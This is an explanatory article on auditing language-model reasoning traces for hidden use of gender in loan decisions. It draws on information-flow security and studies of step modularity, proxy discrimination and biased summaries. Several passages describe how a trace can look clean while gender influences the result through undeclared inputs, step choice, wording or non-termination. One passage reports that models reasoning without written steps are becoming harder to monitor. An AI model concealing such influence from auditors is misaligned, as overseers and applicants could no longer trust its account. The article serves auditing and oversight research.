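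Matching also exposes values taken from the wrong place. In a medical example from Leng and colleagues, a model tested a rule against the wrong measurement from the patient's notes and still reached the right answer. A script that traced the number to its source would detect the error.

The script should treat an argument that matches neither the form nor any earlier output as tainted, unless its value is on a list that the bank fixed in advance. For example, the model might write `weigh(0.30, "stable", 0.35)`, where the threshold 0.35 has no such match. Because the model writes the threshold after reading the form, it could write 0.35 for men and 0.28 for women, and in each trace the number would look like a constant. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) puts constants in the lowest security class because a fixed number carries no information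 about any other value. That reasoning applies to ordinary software, where a programmer writes the constants before anyone applies, but not to a threshold the model writes for each applicant.

### Label creep

In the second variant, every value is tainted from the first line on, although the model only read the form. A checker that flags every trace in this way doesn't help the auditor. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, call this problem label creep. Labels accumulate as a computation proceeds, until its results carry labels too strict for their intended use.

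The remedy is for each step to declare single fields. Denning and Denning made the same distinction for records, which are bundles of named fields like the bank's form. Each field can have its own security class, but an operation that copies the whole record to a file must satisfy the restrictions on every field. Existing traces don't always declare single fields. In Cohen and Cohen's sports task, for instance, the first step takes the whole sentence as input. That is harmless for a question about sport, but a lending trace should start with the individual entries.

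Narrow declarations don't help when a label belongs on the data. If a lender lawfully uses age in a scoring step, the label "age" will stick to every later value, including the decision, and the auditor will need a stated exception to remove it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in simulated teams of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases. An agent that touched sensitive data kept the label permanently. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly and when a few agents handled all the sensitive data. But labels still spread under the best arrangement the researchers considered, so they concluded that such systems also need a way to remove them.

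The cautious rule is even stricter for a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that, at present, we can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything in its input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this rule in one of its designs, where a response takes the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. The paper describes the rule as sound but possibly too conservative. Under this rule, "stable" would be tainted in all three of the bank's traces, because the model's input included the gender entry each time. Every decision the model made from a form with a gender entry would also be tainted.

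The declared flow avoids this by providing fine labels, but the checker has to trust that each step used the inputs it listed and nothing else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label what a model reads as an open challenge, because a model processes its input as one stream of tokens that may mix several sources.

### When would a clean trace imply noninterference?

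How much trust is necessary becomes clear from the probability that the model writes a particular trace. As before, g is the applicant's gender and u is the rest of the form. Step i has a name f_i, arguments x_i and an output y_i, and h_i is everything in the trace before that step. The model writes from left to right, so the probability of the trace is a product with two factors for each step:

Pr[trace | g, u] = product over all i of Pr[f_i, x_i | h_i, g, u] × Pr[y_i | f_i, x_i, h_i, g, u].

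The first factor is the probability that the model chooses this step with these arguments. The second is the probability that it then writes this output. Stopping after the last step counts as one more choice. The equation holds for any language model, and g appears in every factor because the form stays in the model's input throughout. For g to drop out, and for the decision to be independent of it, four conditions are enough:

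1. Every argument is a correct copy of a permitted field or of an earlier output, and the permitted fields stay fixed when the attribute changes.
2. Every step is modular, meaning that its output depends only on the step's name and its declared inputs.
3. The choice of steps and arguments depends only on untainted values.
4. The decision is the output of the last step.

The second condition comes from Cohen and Cohen, who call a step modular if earlier text other than its inputs does not affect the probabilities of its output. They note that a trace made of modular steps still depends on which steps the model chooses and which inputs it gives them. Conditions 1 and 3 deal with those choices.

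The proof is by induction along the trace. Take two forms that differ only in gender. Before the first step, both traces are empty. Now suppose that some opening part of a trace is equally probable for the man and the woman. The untainted values are the same for both, so by condition 3 the model is equally likely to choose `summarise_history` next and to give it the employment history. By condition 1 the step receives the same text in both cases, and by condition 2 it is equally likely to return "stable". The longer opening part is therefore also equally probable for both. Repeating this argument for each later step shows that every complete trace has the same probability for the man as for the woman. By condition 4, the probability of approval is the sum of the probabilities of all traces whose last output is "approve", so it is also the same. If this holds for every possible form, the model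 satisfies the version of noninterference that compares probabilities.

A clean trace can also contain a tainted step whose output never reaches the answer, such as one that takes gender and returns "Dear Ms Smith". The induction still works if we leave out such steps, as long as their outputs don't affect which other steps are taken.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of breaking the second condition. Suppose the model always takes the four steps in the same order. Given a certain employment history, it writes "stable" 80% of the time. It follows "stable" with "acceptable risk" 90% of the time, and "acceptable risk" always leads to "approve". The bank's trace then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% for any applicant with that history. If `summarise_history` is not modular, and the model writes "stable" for only 60% of women with the same history, the probability for women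 falls to 54%. In both cases, an auditor reading an approved woman's trace sees the same four lines, and the checker reports the trace as clean.

The conditions must also hold for every trace the model could write, not just the one on file. Suppose that in 60% of runs, whatever the applicant's gender, the model writes the bank's clean trace and approves the loan. In the other 40%, it passes gender to `summarise_history`, then approves men and rejects women. The clean trace is equally probable for both genders and meets all four conditions, yet men always get the loan and women get it 60% of the time. An auditor who checked a sample of the bank's traces would quickly catch this, because about two in five would be tainted.

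### Which conditions can an auditor check?

The auditor can check most of condition 1 with the form and the trace. A script can compare each argument with its supposed source character by character. Whether the permitted fields stay fixed depends on how the auditor defines a change in gender. If the employment history refers to the applicant as "she", the auditor has to decide whether the pronoun changes with the gender entry. If it does, the history also changes with gender and needs its own label, unless the bank removes the pronouns first.

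A checker can also see whether condition 4 holds. In Cohen and Cohen's format, the model writes a final answer after the last step, and nothing forces it to repeat that step's output, so it could write "deny" after `decide` had returned "approve". A script can compare the two with each other and with the letter the bank sent.

Conditions 2 and 3 also concern the run in which the applicant has the other gender, and the trace doesn't record that run. Cohen and Cohen test condition 2 with a separate experiment in which the model repeats a step without the rest of the trace. Condition 3 fails if, for example, the model adds a step to verify the employment history only when the applicant is a woman.

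The check is still useful because it narrows the search. If conditions 1 and 4 hold in all of the model's traces and every trace is clean, but gender still changes the probability of approval, then gender must have entered through an undeclared input to some step or through the choice of steps and arguments.

### How program analysis differs

Passing labels forward gives much stronger results for ordinary software. Denning and Denning built their check into a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. For the statement `c := a*2 + b`, the compiler combines the security classes of `a` and `b` and accepts the statement only if information of that combined class may flow to `c`. The compiler derives the labels on intermediate results from the same code the machine will run, so they cover every input to the calculation.

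The compiler can also check flows through conditional statements. Denning and Denning give the example `y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`, where `x` is either 0 or 1. At the end `y` equals `x`, although no statement copies one to the other. When `x` is 1, the machine skips the second assignment, and a log of that run would show only a constant being assigned to `y`. The compiler analyzes the skipped statement too, and checks whether information about `x` is allowed to flow into every variable that the statement could change. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a method that labels data only during a run misses such skipped paths, a weakness the auditor's script shares.

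Denning and Denning prove by induction on the structure of the program that their compiler certifies only secure programs. However, it also rejects some secure ones. For instance, it would reject a program because of an assignment that could run only if `x` were both zero and not zero. They show that some such imprecision is unavoidable, because an exact test could also decide whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which is provably impossible. A program analyser may therefore raise false alarms, but it misses no violations within the limits of its theorem. A checker for traces can err in both directions, by flagging a gender entry that the model ignored or by passing a trace in which gender had an undeclared influence.

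Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, thought earlier arguments for the method were too informal, so they restated the method as a type system, a set of rules that assigns a security level to each part of a program. They proved that if a program follows the rules and finishes, changing its secret inputs cannot change its public results. Snelting and Wasserrab (2008), in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System*, later gave a formal proof of this for a simple programming language. The 1996 theorem fails once a program can draw random numbers, because two runs from the same starting point may then differ. The four conditions avoid this by comparing probabilities.

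Volpano and colleagues also objected to proofs that attach a label to each value during a run and then show that the analysis agrees with those labels. Such a proof assumes, without proving it, that the labels are right. This objection applies with more force to a reasoning trace. The labels in those proofs at least followed the operations that the machine carried out, while the labels in the bank's trace follow only the model's own list of inputs.

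Denning and Denning explain that functions such as sine or logarithm compute their result entirely from their inputs and constants, so a compiler can treat a call to one like any other expression and combine the labels of its inputs. A checker could treat a modular step the same way. But a compiler can confirm that a function reads nothing else by examining its code, and `summarise_history` has no code to examine, so a checker cannot confirm this the same way.

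Developers who use language models inside ordinary software face the same gap. *SPA* (2026) works around it by having an AI agent make a plan first. The system passes labels through the plan's data and control dependencies and checks them before carrying out the plan. The labels therefore describe steps the system is about to take, whereas the bank's checker reads an account of steps the model has supposedly already taken.

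In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead tried to infer which inputs a model uses. They studied programs that insert text into a prompt and then act on the model's reply, and asked whether an attacker's text could reach a dangerous command. When they assumed that all inserted text reaches the reply, they caught every real case, but only 31% of the warnings were right. They then had three language models compare each inserted text with the reply and classify how the reply used the text, from "copied" to "ignored". Combining these classifications with an analysis of the surrounding code raised the share of correct warnings to 73% while still catching 94% of the real cases.

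They acknowledge that their method is sound only if the classifications are right. Some were wrong. In one case, the labelling models marked an instruction as "ignored" although it had shaped the style of the reply. An applicant's gender would be especially easy to misclassify this way. If it changed the summary from "patchy" to "stable", the word itself would not reveal that influence, and anyone who compared the form with the output would probably conclude that the model had ignored gender.

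## How can an attribute influence a decision without being declared?

An applicant's gender can change the bank's decision even if no step lists it as an input. The model might take different steps for women, pick different facts from the same employment history, or choose a different word for the same risk. It might not need the gender entry, because the rest of the form can reveal gender. Security researchers described the software versions of several of these routes decades ago.

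### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the results but doesn't want the program to pass the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The owner gets a copy of the bill, for example, so the program could hide a digit in the price:

```
fee := 100 + last_digit(income)
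```

A fee of 107 would tell the owner that the customer's income ends in 7. A bill is at least meant to carry some information. Lampson called a route that was not meant to carry any a covert channel, and gave the example of a program's effect on the load of a shared computer:

```
if bit = 1 then calculate_hard() else wait()
```

Another program on the same machine can read the bit by noticing whether its own work slows down.

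Lampson pointed out that a customer has evidence when a program gives wrong results, but usually has none when it leaks data. Similarly, the bank's auditor can catch a wrong debt ratio by recalculating it from the trace, but a trace shaped by gender can look ordinary. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

The bank's problem differs from Lampson's in two ways. First, the leak need not be deliberate. If the bank's model learned from loan officers who checked women's papers more closely, it may do the same. Second, the information about gender has to reach the model's own decision, not an outsider. Denning and Denning listed power consumption and electromagnetic radiation among the channels their compiler could not check. Neither affects the loan decision, but the order, length and wording of the trace can, because the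 model computes each new token from everything it has written so far.

### Steps that appear for one group only

Denning and Denning distinguished explicit from implicit flows. In an explicit flow, the program passes on a secret value, as in `y := x`. In an implicit flow, the secret value only determines whether the program runs another instruction, as in `y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`, which their compiler catches.

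The same thing could happen in the loan example. Suppose the model writes the usual four steps for a man, and for a woman with an identical form it writes this:

```
ratio(1200, 4000)                   returns 0.30
summarise_history(history)          returns "stable"
verify(history)                     returns "five-month gap"
weigh(0.30, "stable", "five-month gap")   returns "uncertain risk"
decide("uncertain risk")            returns "deny"
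```

No step takes gender as an input, so neither trace shows its use. Each step may also be modular, since `verify` would have found the same gap in the man's history if the model had run it. Gender affected only the decision to run `verify`. If this check finds a gap in 20% of "stable" histories, and a gap always leads to a denial, one in five of these women loses a loan that a man with the same form would get. An auditor who reads only the woman's file sees a careful review and a plausible reason for the denial, and can detect the discrimination only by comparing her file with the man's.

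The compiler can read the condition after `if` in the code. A trace shows that the model wrote `verify` next, but not the condition under which it would have skipped that step. If the checker assumed that every choice of step depends on gender, it would flag every trace.

With enough files, the auditor could count how often each step appears for men and for women. A step that appears only in women's traces would be a strong clue. A smaller difference would be harder to interpret, because women may have more gaps in their histories, and a fair model would then verify women's histories more often. The auditor would have to compare applicants with similar histories, or run the model on counterfactual pairs.

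This route is inferred from software. It could occur in any model that chooses its own steps, but the example does not show how often models choose steps based on gender.

### The choice of facts and words

An implicit flow can also run through the place where a program puts a value. In another of Denning and Denning's examples, a list contains only zeros until the program executes one instruction:

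```
a[i] := 1
```

The value written is always 1. But anyone who searches the list for the 1 learns the value of `i`.

When a model summarizes an employment history, it chooses which parts to pass on. From the same history, it might pass on "eight years with one employer" for a man and "two short jobs before that" for a woman. A script would find both statements in the history, so every argument would be a correct copy of a permitted field even though the model's choice depended on gender.

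*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) demonstrated this kind of selection in a language model. The study used 617 descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers for a London local authority. A model rewrote each description with the other gender, and Rickman kept only the pairs whose sentences matched in number and length, apart from gendered words. Four models then summarized both versions at several lengths.

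Google's Gemma gave more space to physical and mental health in its summaries of men, described men's conditions more directly, and more often played down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of the measures, while two models from 2019 showed some. Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024, so we can't tell much from these results about how common the problem is today, but they show that one model can have the problem when a similar one doesn't.

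Rickman separates inclusion bias, where the summaries cover different topics, from linguistic bias, where they cover the same topic in different language. Either could affect `summarise_history`. Rickman is concerned that women could receive fewer services if a summary understates their needs. This is plausible, but the study measured only the summaries, not the decisions based on them.

Differences in wording are often a matter of probability. Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate this with a program that sometimes reveals a four-digit PIN and otherwise prints a random number:

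```
with probability p:   output := PIN
otherwise:            output := random number from 0 to 9999
```

Any four-digit number can appear whatever the PIN is, so a single output doesn't prove what the PIN is. Over many runs, though, the PIN appears more often than any other number. Likewise, the bank's model might write either "acceptable risk" or "borderline risk" for the same form, but write "borderline" more often for women. The `decide` step could then treat "borderline" more strictly for everyone, as it should.

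Gemma's word counts show that gender can shift a model's wording, but we can only infer that it also shifts short risk labels such as "acceptable". Text can carry information that its readers do not notice, so a label may depend on gender even if an auditor sees nothing odd in it. Software for comparing the wording can also mislead. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive a text is, and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions of the original descriptions differently.

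### Length, delay and missing answers

A program can reveal a secret by how long it takes:

```
if secret = 1 then long_task()
```

A slower approval is still an approval, so this alone would not violate noninterference for the bank's decision. But Sabelfeld and Myers show how a delay can turn into a different result when two processes run at the same time:

```
process A:   if secret = 1 then long_task();  result := 1
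process B:   result := 0
```

If the secret is 1, process A is slow and will probably write last, making the result 1. Otherwise, process B may well write last, making it 0.

A limit on the length of the trace could have a similar effect at the bank. If the model tends to write more steps for women, their applications will reach the limit more often, and the bank's software might deny any application without an answer. The number of steps could also affect the decision when the trace stays within the limit, since a longer trace contains more text that can influence the model's answer.

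Some evidence suggests that the course of a trace is related to bias. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) counted the tokens that mark a transition in a model's thinking. For questions with an ambiguous context, traces with up to two such tokens did about equally well, but accuracy and bias scores became sharply worse from three onward. In a separate check of 300 examples, 85% repeated a stereotype and 74% brought in irrelevant information, such as facts that were not in the input. The correlation between transitions and biased answers doesn't show that changing a person's gender changes the number of steps, which remains an inference.

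Some runs never produce an answer at all, and whether a program finishes can depend on a secret:

```
if secret = 0 then loop_forever()
public := 0
```

Many proofs of noninterference ignore runs that do not finish. Volpano and colleagues' theorem, for instance, covers only programs that do. Researchers often justified this by saying that such a program leaks at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this is wrong for programs that produce output along the way:

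```
for i = 0 to maximum
    output i
    if i = secret then loop_forever()
```

The program publicly outputs each number as it counts upward and gets stuck when it reaches the secret number. Checkers in the tradition of Denning and Denning accept the program because the inner `if` neither assigns nor outputs anything. In an experiment, Askarov and colleagues used this method to extract a 32-bit secret in under six seconds.

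They also proved that an attacker can do little better than such a count. To learn the secret reliably, an attacker needs roughly twice as many outputs for each extra bit, so learning a credit card number would take about 18 and a half days, and learning a 128-bit encryption key is infeasible. This limit does not protect the bank's applicants, because a gender entry with two possible values contains only one bit. A method that tolerates a leak of one bit per run therefore tolerates a complete leak of the applicant's gender.

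An application that ends without a decision is the reasoning-trace counterpart of a program that never finishes. The model might reach the length limit, refuse to answer or write a trace that the bank's software cannot parse. Suppose 100 men and 100 women submit the same form. The model approves every man but finishes only 90 of the women's traces, approving all 90. An auditor who examines only finished cases finds 190 clean traces and equal approval rates, even though ten women have no loan. This example is also an inference from software, but the auditor can guard against this problem by treating "no decision" as a third outcome alongside approval and denial.

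Old leaks of this kind are easy to reintroduce. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a skipped-branch leak and a leak through termination in an existing system that tracks information for AI agents. They designed an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that it satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. Their theorem, like most in the field, does not cover leaks through termination.

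### Proxies in anonymised CVs

If the bank deleted the gender entry before the model received the form, the model could no longer use that entry, but it might use other facts that correlate with gender. It could use such a proxy openly, without a hidden channel, because the proxy is a permitted input.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 language models on anonymised CVs, with no names, for jobs in Singapore. They generated one CV for each of 100 job descriptions from 20 occupations, then made 40 versions of each CV that differed only in a final section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each version followed the stereotype of one of eight groups, formed by combining four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) with two genders. For example, one Chinese man's CV listed Mandarin, robotics club and building computers, and one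 Indian woman's listed Tamil, Indian dance and sewing traditional outfits.

The models could easily tell the groups apart. Those tested for this had F1 scores between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. F1 combines false and missed classifications, and a score of 1 means every answer was right.

Ethnicity could be inferred almost entirely from the languages, but gender was inferred from several weak clues together. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 for gender when it saw only the languages, no better than with none of the four fields. Its score rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with all four. An auditor who looks for proxies one field at a time could therefore underestimate how much a form reveals.

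Tan and colleagues measured the effect on hiring in two ways. In the first, a model compared each CV with a neutral version that lacked the final section. They ran every comparison in both orders and counted a tie as half a win. The average gap between the most and least successful groups was 6.5 percentage points. In occupations with a rough gender balance, Chinese-associated CVs won 64.8% of the time and Indian-associated ones 58.0%.

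In the second, the model scored each CV separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted the jobs for which each group reached the highest score. Since the qualifications were identical, all eight groups should have shared the top score every time. On average, a group reached it for only about 30% of jobs, and the gap between groups was 6.3 points. The models were thus very sensitive to details irrelevant to the job, and part of that sensitivity consistently favoured some groups. Chinese men most often came first, while Malay and Indian candidates tended to rank lowest. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models gave scores, but only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates in the direct comparisons.

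Robotics club may be a legitimate point in a candidate's favour. To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues ran four of the models on CVs that differed from the neutral version only in the languages listed, for jobs with no stated language requirement. All four chose the Chinese-associated version most often. The gap between groups ranged from 0.8 points for one of Mistral's models to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. Some employers in Singapore may value Mandarin without asking for it, but the job descriptions gave the models no indication of this.

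The CVs were artificial and deliberately stereotyped, so the figures measure how easily such clues sway a model, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

### Does asking for reasons help?

Tan and colleagues repeated both tests, this time telling the models to write two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict. The table gives averages over the 18 models. The distance from the ideal is 0 if the models ignore the added details and 1 at the opposite extreme.

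| Measure | No explanation | With explanation | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: gap between groups | 0.065 | 0.072 | 9 | 9 |
| Comparison: distance from ideal | 0.201 | 0.222 | 6 | 12 |
| Scoring: gap between groups | 0.063 | 0.072 | 8 | 10 |
| Scoring: distance from ideal | 0.702 | 0.759 | 9 | 9 |

All four averages rose slightly, but the models split almost evenly on three of the measures, and the 6 to 12 split on the fourth could easily be chance. The paper's abstract warns that asking for explanations "may amplify bias". It did in some models, but the data do not show a general effect in either direction.

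*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models for implicit stereotypes with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning greatly reduced bias in GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference in Gemini and Llama models. The effect also varied by topic, with the largest reduction for a stereotype linking race with guilt and almost no reduction for one about skin tone.

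A model may decide differently when it writes a trace than when it doesn't. Auditors should therefore test the bank's model in exactly the format that the bank uses for real applications.

### Why noninterference permits proxies

An anonymised CV has no gender entry to change, so the model automatically satisfies noninterference, even if it infers the applicant's gender from netball and pottery and lowers the score for that reason. A declared step such as `rate_interests("netball, pottery")` would not show gender as an input either.

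The auditor can make the test stricter by also forbidding hobbies and languages as inputs. Tan and colleagues effectively ran this stricter test, since their CVs differed only in the final section, and the models failed. But a bank can't forbid every field that correlates with gender, because income and employment history often do.

A regulator may object to a proxy that noninterference allows. Two lenders might both favour graduates of a certain college, one because it has found that they repay more reliably, and the other because it wants fewer female customers and knows that the college admits mostly men. Their models could write identical traces that declare college as an input. The American credit rule still forbids the second lender's deliberate use of a proxy, and the European ban on indirect discrimination might require the first lender to justify its preference too.

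These rules depend on the lender's purpose or on whether it can justify the effect, and the declared flow shows neither. If the model infers gender from the college and acts on that inference inside a step called `weigh`, the trace will look the same as if it had used the college only to predict repayment. A regulator can still start with the trace and, if it lists college as an input, ask the lender to explain why.

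## Do reasoning steps use only the inputs they declare?

Not always. In the most direct experiments so far, most steps showed no sign of using anything beyond their declared inputs, but a few did, and one experiment shows how easily a model can do it. Cohen and Cohen ran these experiments to test whether steps are modular, which is one of the four conditions under which a clean trace would imply noninterference. With f_i, x_i and y_i again standing for a step's name, inputs and output, the step is modular when

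Pr[y_i | f_i, x_i] = Pr[y_i | everything written before y_i].

The text on the right includes the original question. For example, `sport_for('hit a home run')` is modular if the model is equally likely to return "baseball" whoever the sentence is about.

### A step with a missing input

Cohen and Cohen first broke a step on purpose. In their task about sports sentences, `consistent_sports` compares the player's sport with the sport of the action. They removed the first of these two inputs, so that a trace would end like this:

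```
Calling sport_for('Lionel Messi')...
...sport_for returned 'soccer'
Calling sport_for('hit a home run')...
...sport_for returned 'baseball'
Calling consistent_sports('baseball')...
...consistent_sports returned False
Final answer: no
```

When the step was not given the player's sport, the model still got 98.4% of the 190 test sentences right, compared with 97.4% when the step had both inputs. That is three errors instead of five, which could easily be chance. The model could not reliably judge whether baseball is consistent with the player's sport without knowing that sport, so it must have got it from somewhere else in the text, either from the line that returned "soccer" or from the name in the question.

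This is a problem for a checker that follows declared inputs. Suppose a form gave the player and the action as separate entries, and a rule prohibited using the player. The checker would apply the label "player" to "soccer" but to nothing after it, because no later step declares "soccer" as an input. It would report no violation, even though the answer depends on who the player is.

Next, Cohen and Cohen forced the step to work with only its declared input. They gave the model a fresh prompt with the usual step descriptions and examples, but asked it to carry out only that step, here `consistent_sports('baseball')`. They then replaced the step's output in the original trace with this new one and had the model write the rest again. The new output matched the original only 56.8% of the time. Random guessing would match 50% of the time, since the step returns True or False. Yet 97.4% of the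 final answers were correct.

The model had often repaired the damage by adding another `consistent_sports` step after the replaced output. It carried out this step with access to the whole trace and got it right. The average trace grew from 4.30 to 4.65 steps, so if every repair added exactly one step, about a third of the traces contained a repair.

Something similar could happen at the bank. An auditor might replace "stable" with a summary the model wrote without seeing the gender entry, and the model might then summarise the history again with the full form in view. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes a related effect, in which models could still recover the right answer from the other steps after researchers altered a single step, even an important one. An auditor who watches only the final answer can therefore miss a large change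 in how the model reached it.

The experiment does not show how often models use undeclared inputs when they don't need them. The `consistent_sports` step was impossible without the missing sport, but a model can summarise an employment history without knowing the applicant's gender. When Cohen and Cohen later tested the same step with both inputs, they found no sign that it used anything else.

### How well do isolated steps work?

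Before testing other steps, Cohen and Cohen checked that the model could carry out a step in isolation. They used 16 kinds of step for which a short Python function could calculate the right output, such as swapping two objects or simplifying part of an arithmetic expression. Over 480 executions, the isolated steps were right 91.0% of the time on average, compared with 97.5% for the same steps inside a full trace. Isolation lowered accuracy for more than half of the 16 kinds and raised it for none.

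Some of the 6.5-point gap comes from the method rather than from undeclared context. An isolated model often kept writing after it had finished the requested step, so the researchers had to decide which part of the text was the output. For `bucket_sort`, a step in a word-sorting task, accuracy was 76.7% if they took the first value returned by a step of that name and 96.7% if they took the last line. The second figure is as high as the step's accuracy inside a trace, so the rule for extracting the output could account for that step's entire gap. The same change of rule lowered accuracy on `rewrite_expression`, an arithmetic step, from 73.3% to 16.7%.

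### The general test

Most steps have no Python function to compare with. Cohen and Cohen therefore generalised the procedure from the sports experiment into a test that does not require knowing a step's right output:

1. Let the model write a complete trace, and choose one step in it.
2. Run that step in isolation on its declared inputs, and replace its output with the new one.
3. Delete everything after that step and have the model write the rest again.
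4. Do this for many questions, and compare the new traces with the originals.

If the step is modular, the new output comes from the same probability distribution as the old one. The trace up to that point is then as probable as before, so the model should continue it in the same variety of ways. Any feature of the finished traces, such as their length, should have the same distribution in both sets. A difference between the sets is evidence that the step is not modular.

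The argument assumes that interrupting a trace and asking the model to continue it does not itself change what the model writes. Cohen and Cohen call this stable incremental generation. To check it, they cut traces at the same step, kept the original output, and had the model write the rest. If the traces still changed, they could not attribute the change to the step.

They compared the number of steps, the sequence of step names, and whether the final answer was right. Earlier researchers had relied on accuracy, which would not have revealed the repairs in the sports experiment.

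| Kind of task | Steps tested | Not modular | "Likely" not modular | Unclear | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Language | 26 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 23 |

The clearest algorithmic failure was `solve_negation`, from a task about true-or-false expressions. Replacing its output changed the sequence of later steps, but interrupting the trace without replacing anything did not. Three other algorithmic steps also seemed to fail, but the interruption itself may have caused those changes. Cohen and Cohen call `rewrite_expression` "likely" to be non-modular, but the evidence they report is thin. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value is 0.24, so differences this large would be common even if every step were modular.

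Both failures among the language steps came from one task, in which the model had to identify the type of error in a translation from German. Measuring correctness revealed none of the failures in either group.

Cohen and Cohen conclude that non-modular steps are rare in language tasks. This is encouraging for the bank, because `summarise_history` is more like summarising a statement or judging whether it is sarcastic than like simplifying an equation. They also picked error-prone language steps, which may have made failures more likely to turn up.

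However, the true number of failures could be higher than two. Cohen and Cohen tested three features for each of 26 steps, and some of these 78 comparisons will look significant by chance. The correction guards against this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but it also makes weaker real effects harder to detect. Without it, 13 comparisons have p-values below 5%, compared with about four expected by chance. These 13 are spread over ten steps. Cohen and Cohen checked the effect of interruption for only three of the ten, so it is unclear whether the other seven were non-modular, were unstable when interrupted, or had low p-values by chance.

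### Applying the test to the bank

The test can show that a step is not modular but cannot confirm modularity. "No significant change" might mean that the step used only its declared inputs, or that the sample was too small to show otherwise. Cohen and Cohen had 30 development examples for each task. With their test for correctness, at least six of the 30 answers would have to change, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% threshold even before the correction. If gender altered one loan decision in twenty, 30 applications would contain only one or two altered decisions, and the test would almost certainly miss them.

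The bank's auditor would also need to compare different features of the trace. If the model always writes the same four steps, their number and order cannot change, and the auditor cannot measure accuracy because a loan application has no known right answer. In principle the test works with any feature, so the auditor could compare the approval rate or the share of histories summarised as "stable".

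Even then, the auditor would have to compare men and women separately. In the earlier example, the model writes "stable" for 80% of men and 60% of women with the same employment history, or 70% overall if the groups are the same size. Suppose it also writes "stable" 70% of the time when it sees only the history. Replacing the original summaries with isolated ones then leaves the overall rate at 70%, so a pooled comparison shows no change. Separate comparisons would show that the rate fell by ten percentage points for men and rose by the same amount for women.

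Cohen and Cohen ran all these tests on one of Anthropic's Sonnet models from 2024, using step definitions they wrote themselves. None of the steps had access to a protected attribute that the model might have tended to use. The results therefore make it plausible that a well-defined step mostly keeps to its declared inputs, but they don't show how often gender would affect a step like `summarise_history`.

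### Removing the passages a step cites

The test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* checks whether the passages a model cites support what it wrote. A verifier assigns each claim a probability with those passages blacked out (p0) and again with the full text (p1), and the test flags the claim if the probability rises too little from p0 to p1. The main experiments required a confidence of 75%.

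The flags separated right answers from wrong ones well when a small Mistral model had to recall a value stated about 2,000 tokens earlier. The model was right in 99.5% of the traces that passed and 63.7% of the flagged traces. The flags separated them less well on QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions, where a trace had to pass under each of four ways of removing the evidence. Only 21% of a Llama model's traces passed. The model was right in 83% of those and 62% of the flagged traces.

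The test is less sensitive to the cited passages than it appears. It measures distance from p0 with a formula whose value grows as a probability moves further above p0. If blacking out the passages brings p0 below the required confidence, the claim passes whenever p1 is at least as high as that confidence, however small the drop. For instance, a claim with a probability of 80% with the full text (p1) and 74% without the cited passages (p0) would pass at a required confidence of 75%, even though the passages add only six points. This may explain why, in one of the paper's synthetic experiments, different ways of removing the evidence changed p0 but never the verdict.

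More importantly for the bank, the probabilities come from the verifier, not the model that wrote the trace. As with declared premises, a model could pass by finding a justification afterwards, which *Attention Deficits* acknowledges.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the modularity test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The 2025 audits by Leng and colleagues, who include both Cohens, examined only the structure of traces and the arithmetic in them. The older results may not carry over, since newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, working without written steps in the institute's tests, solved problems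 that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

The closest newer experiment, in Nakamura's *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026), changed the question instead of isolating a step. It used 50 logic puzzles about invented categories, with premises such as "Stella is a bonkus" and "bonkuses are bunkuses". Nakamura replaced one category name with a new word throughout the premises, ran the model again, and recorded which steps reached a different conclusion. Each puzzle came with a proof, so Nakamura knew which premises each step should depend on.

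An undeclared input would show up as a conclusion that changed without a logical reason. GPT-4o (2024) produced 39 such changes. Nakamura attributes 36 of them to random variation between runs and the other three to changes in earlier steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) produced none in 1,084 pairings of a step with a premise. This is reassuring, but a model has little reason to use an irrelevant premise in a puzzle about bonkuses, whereas a model trained on past loan decisions may have learned that gender helps predict them.

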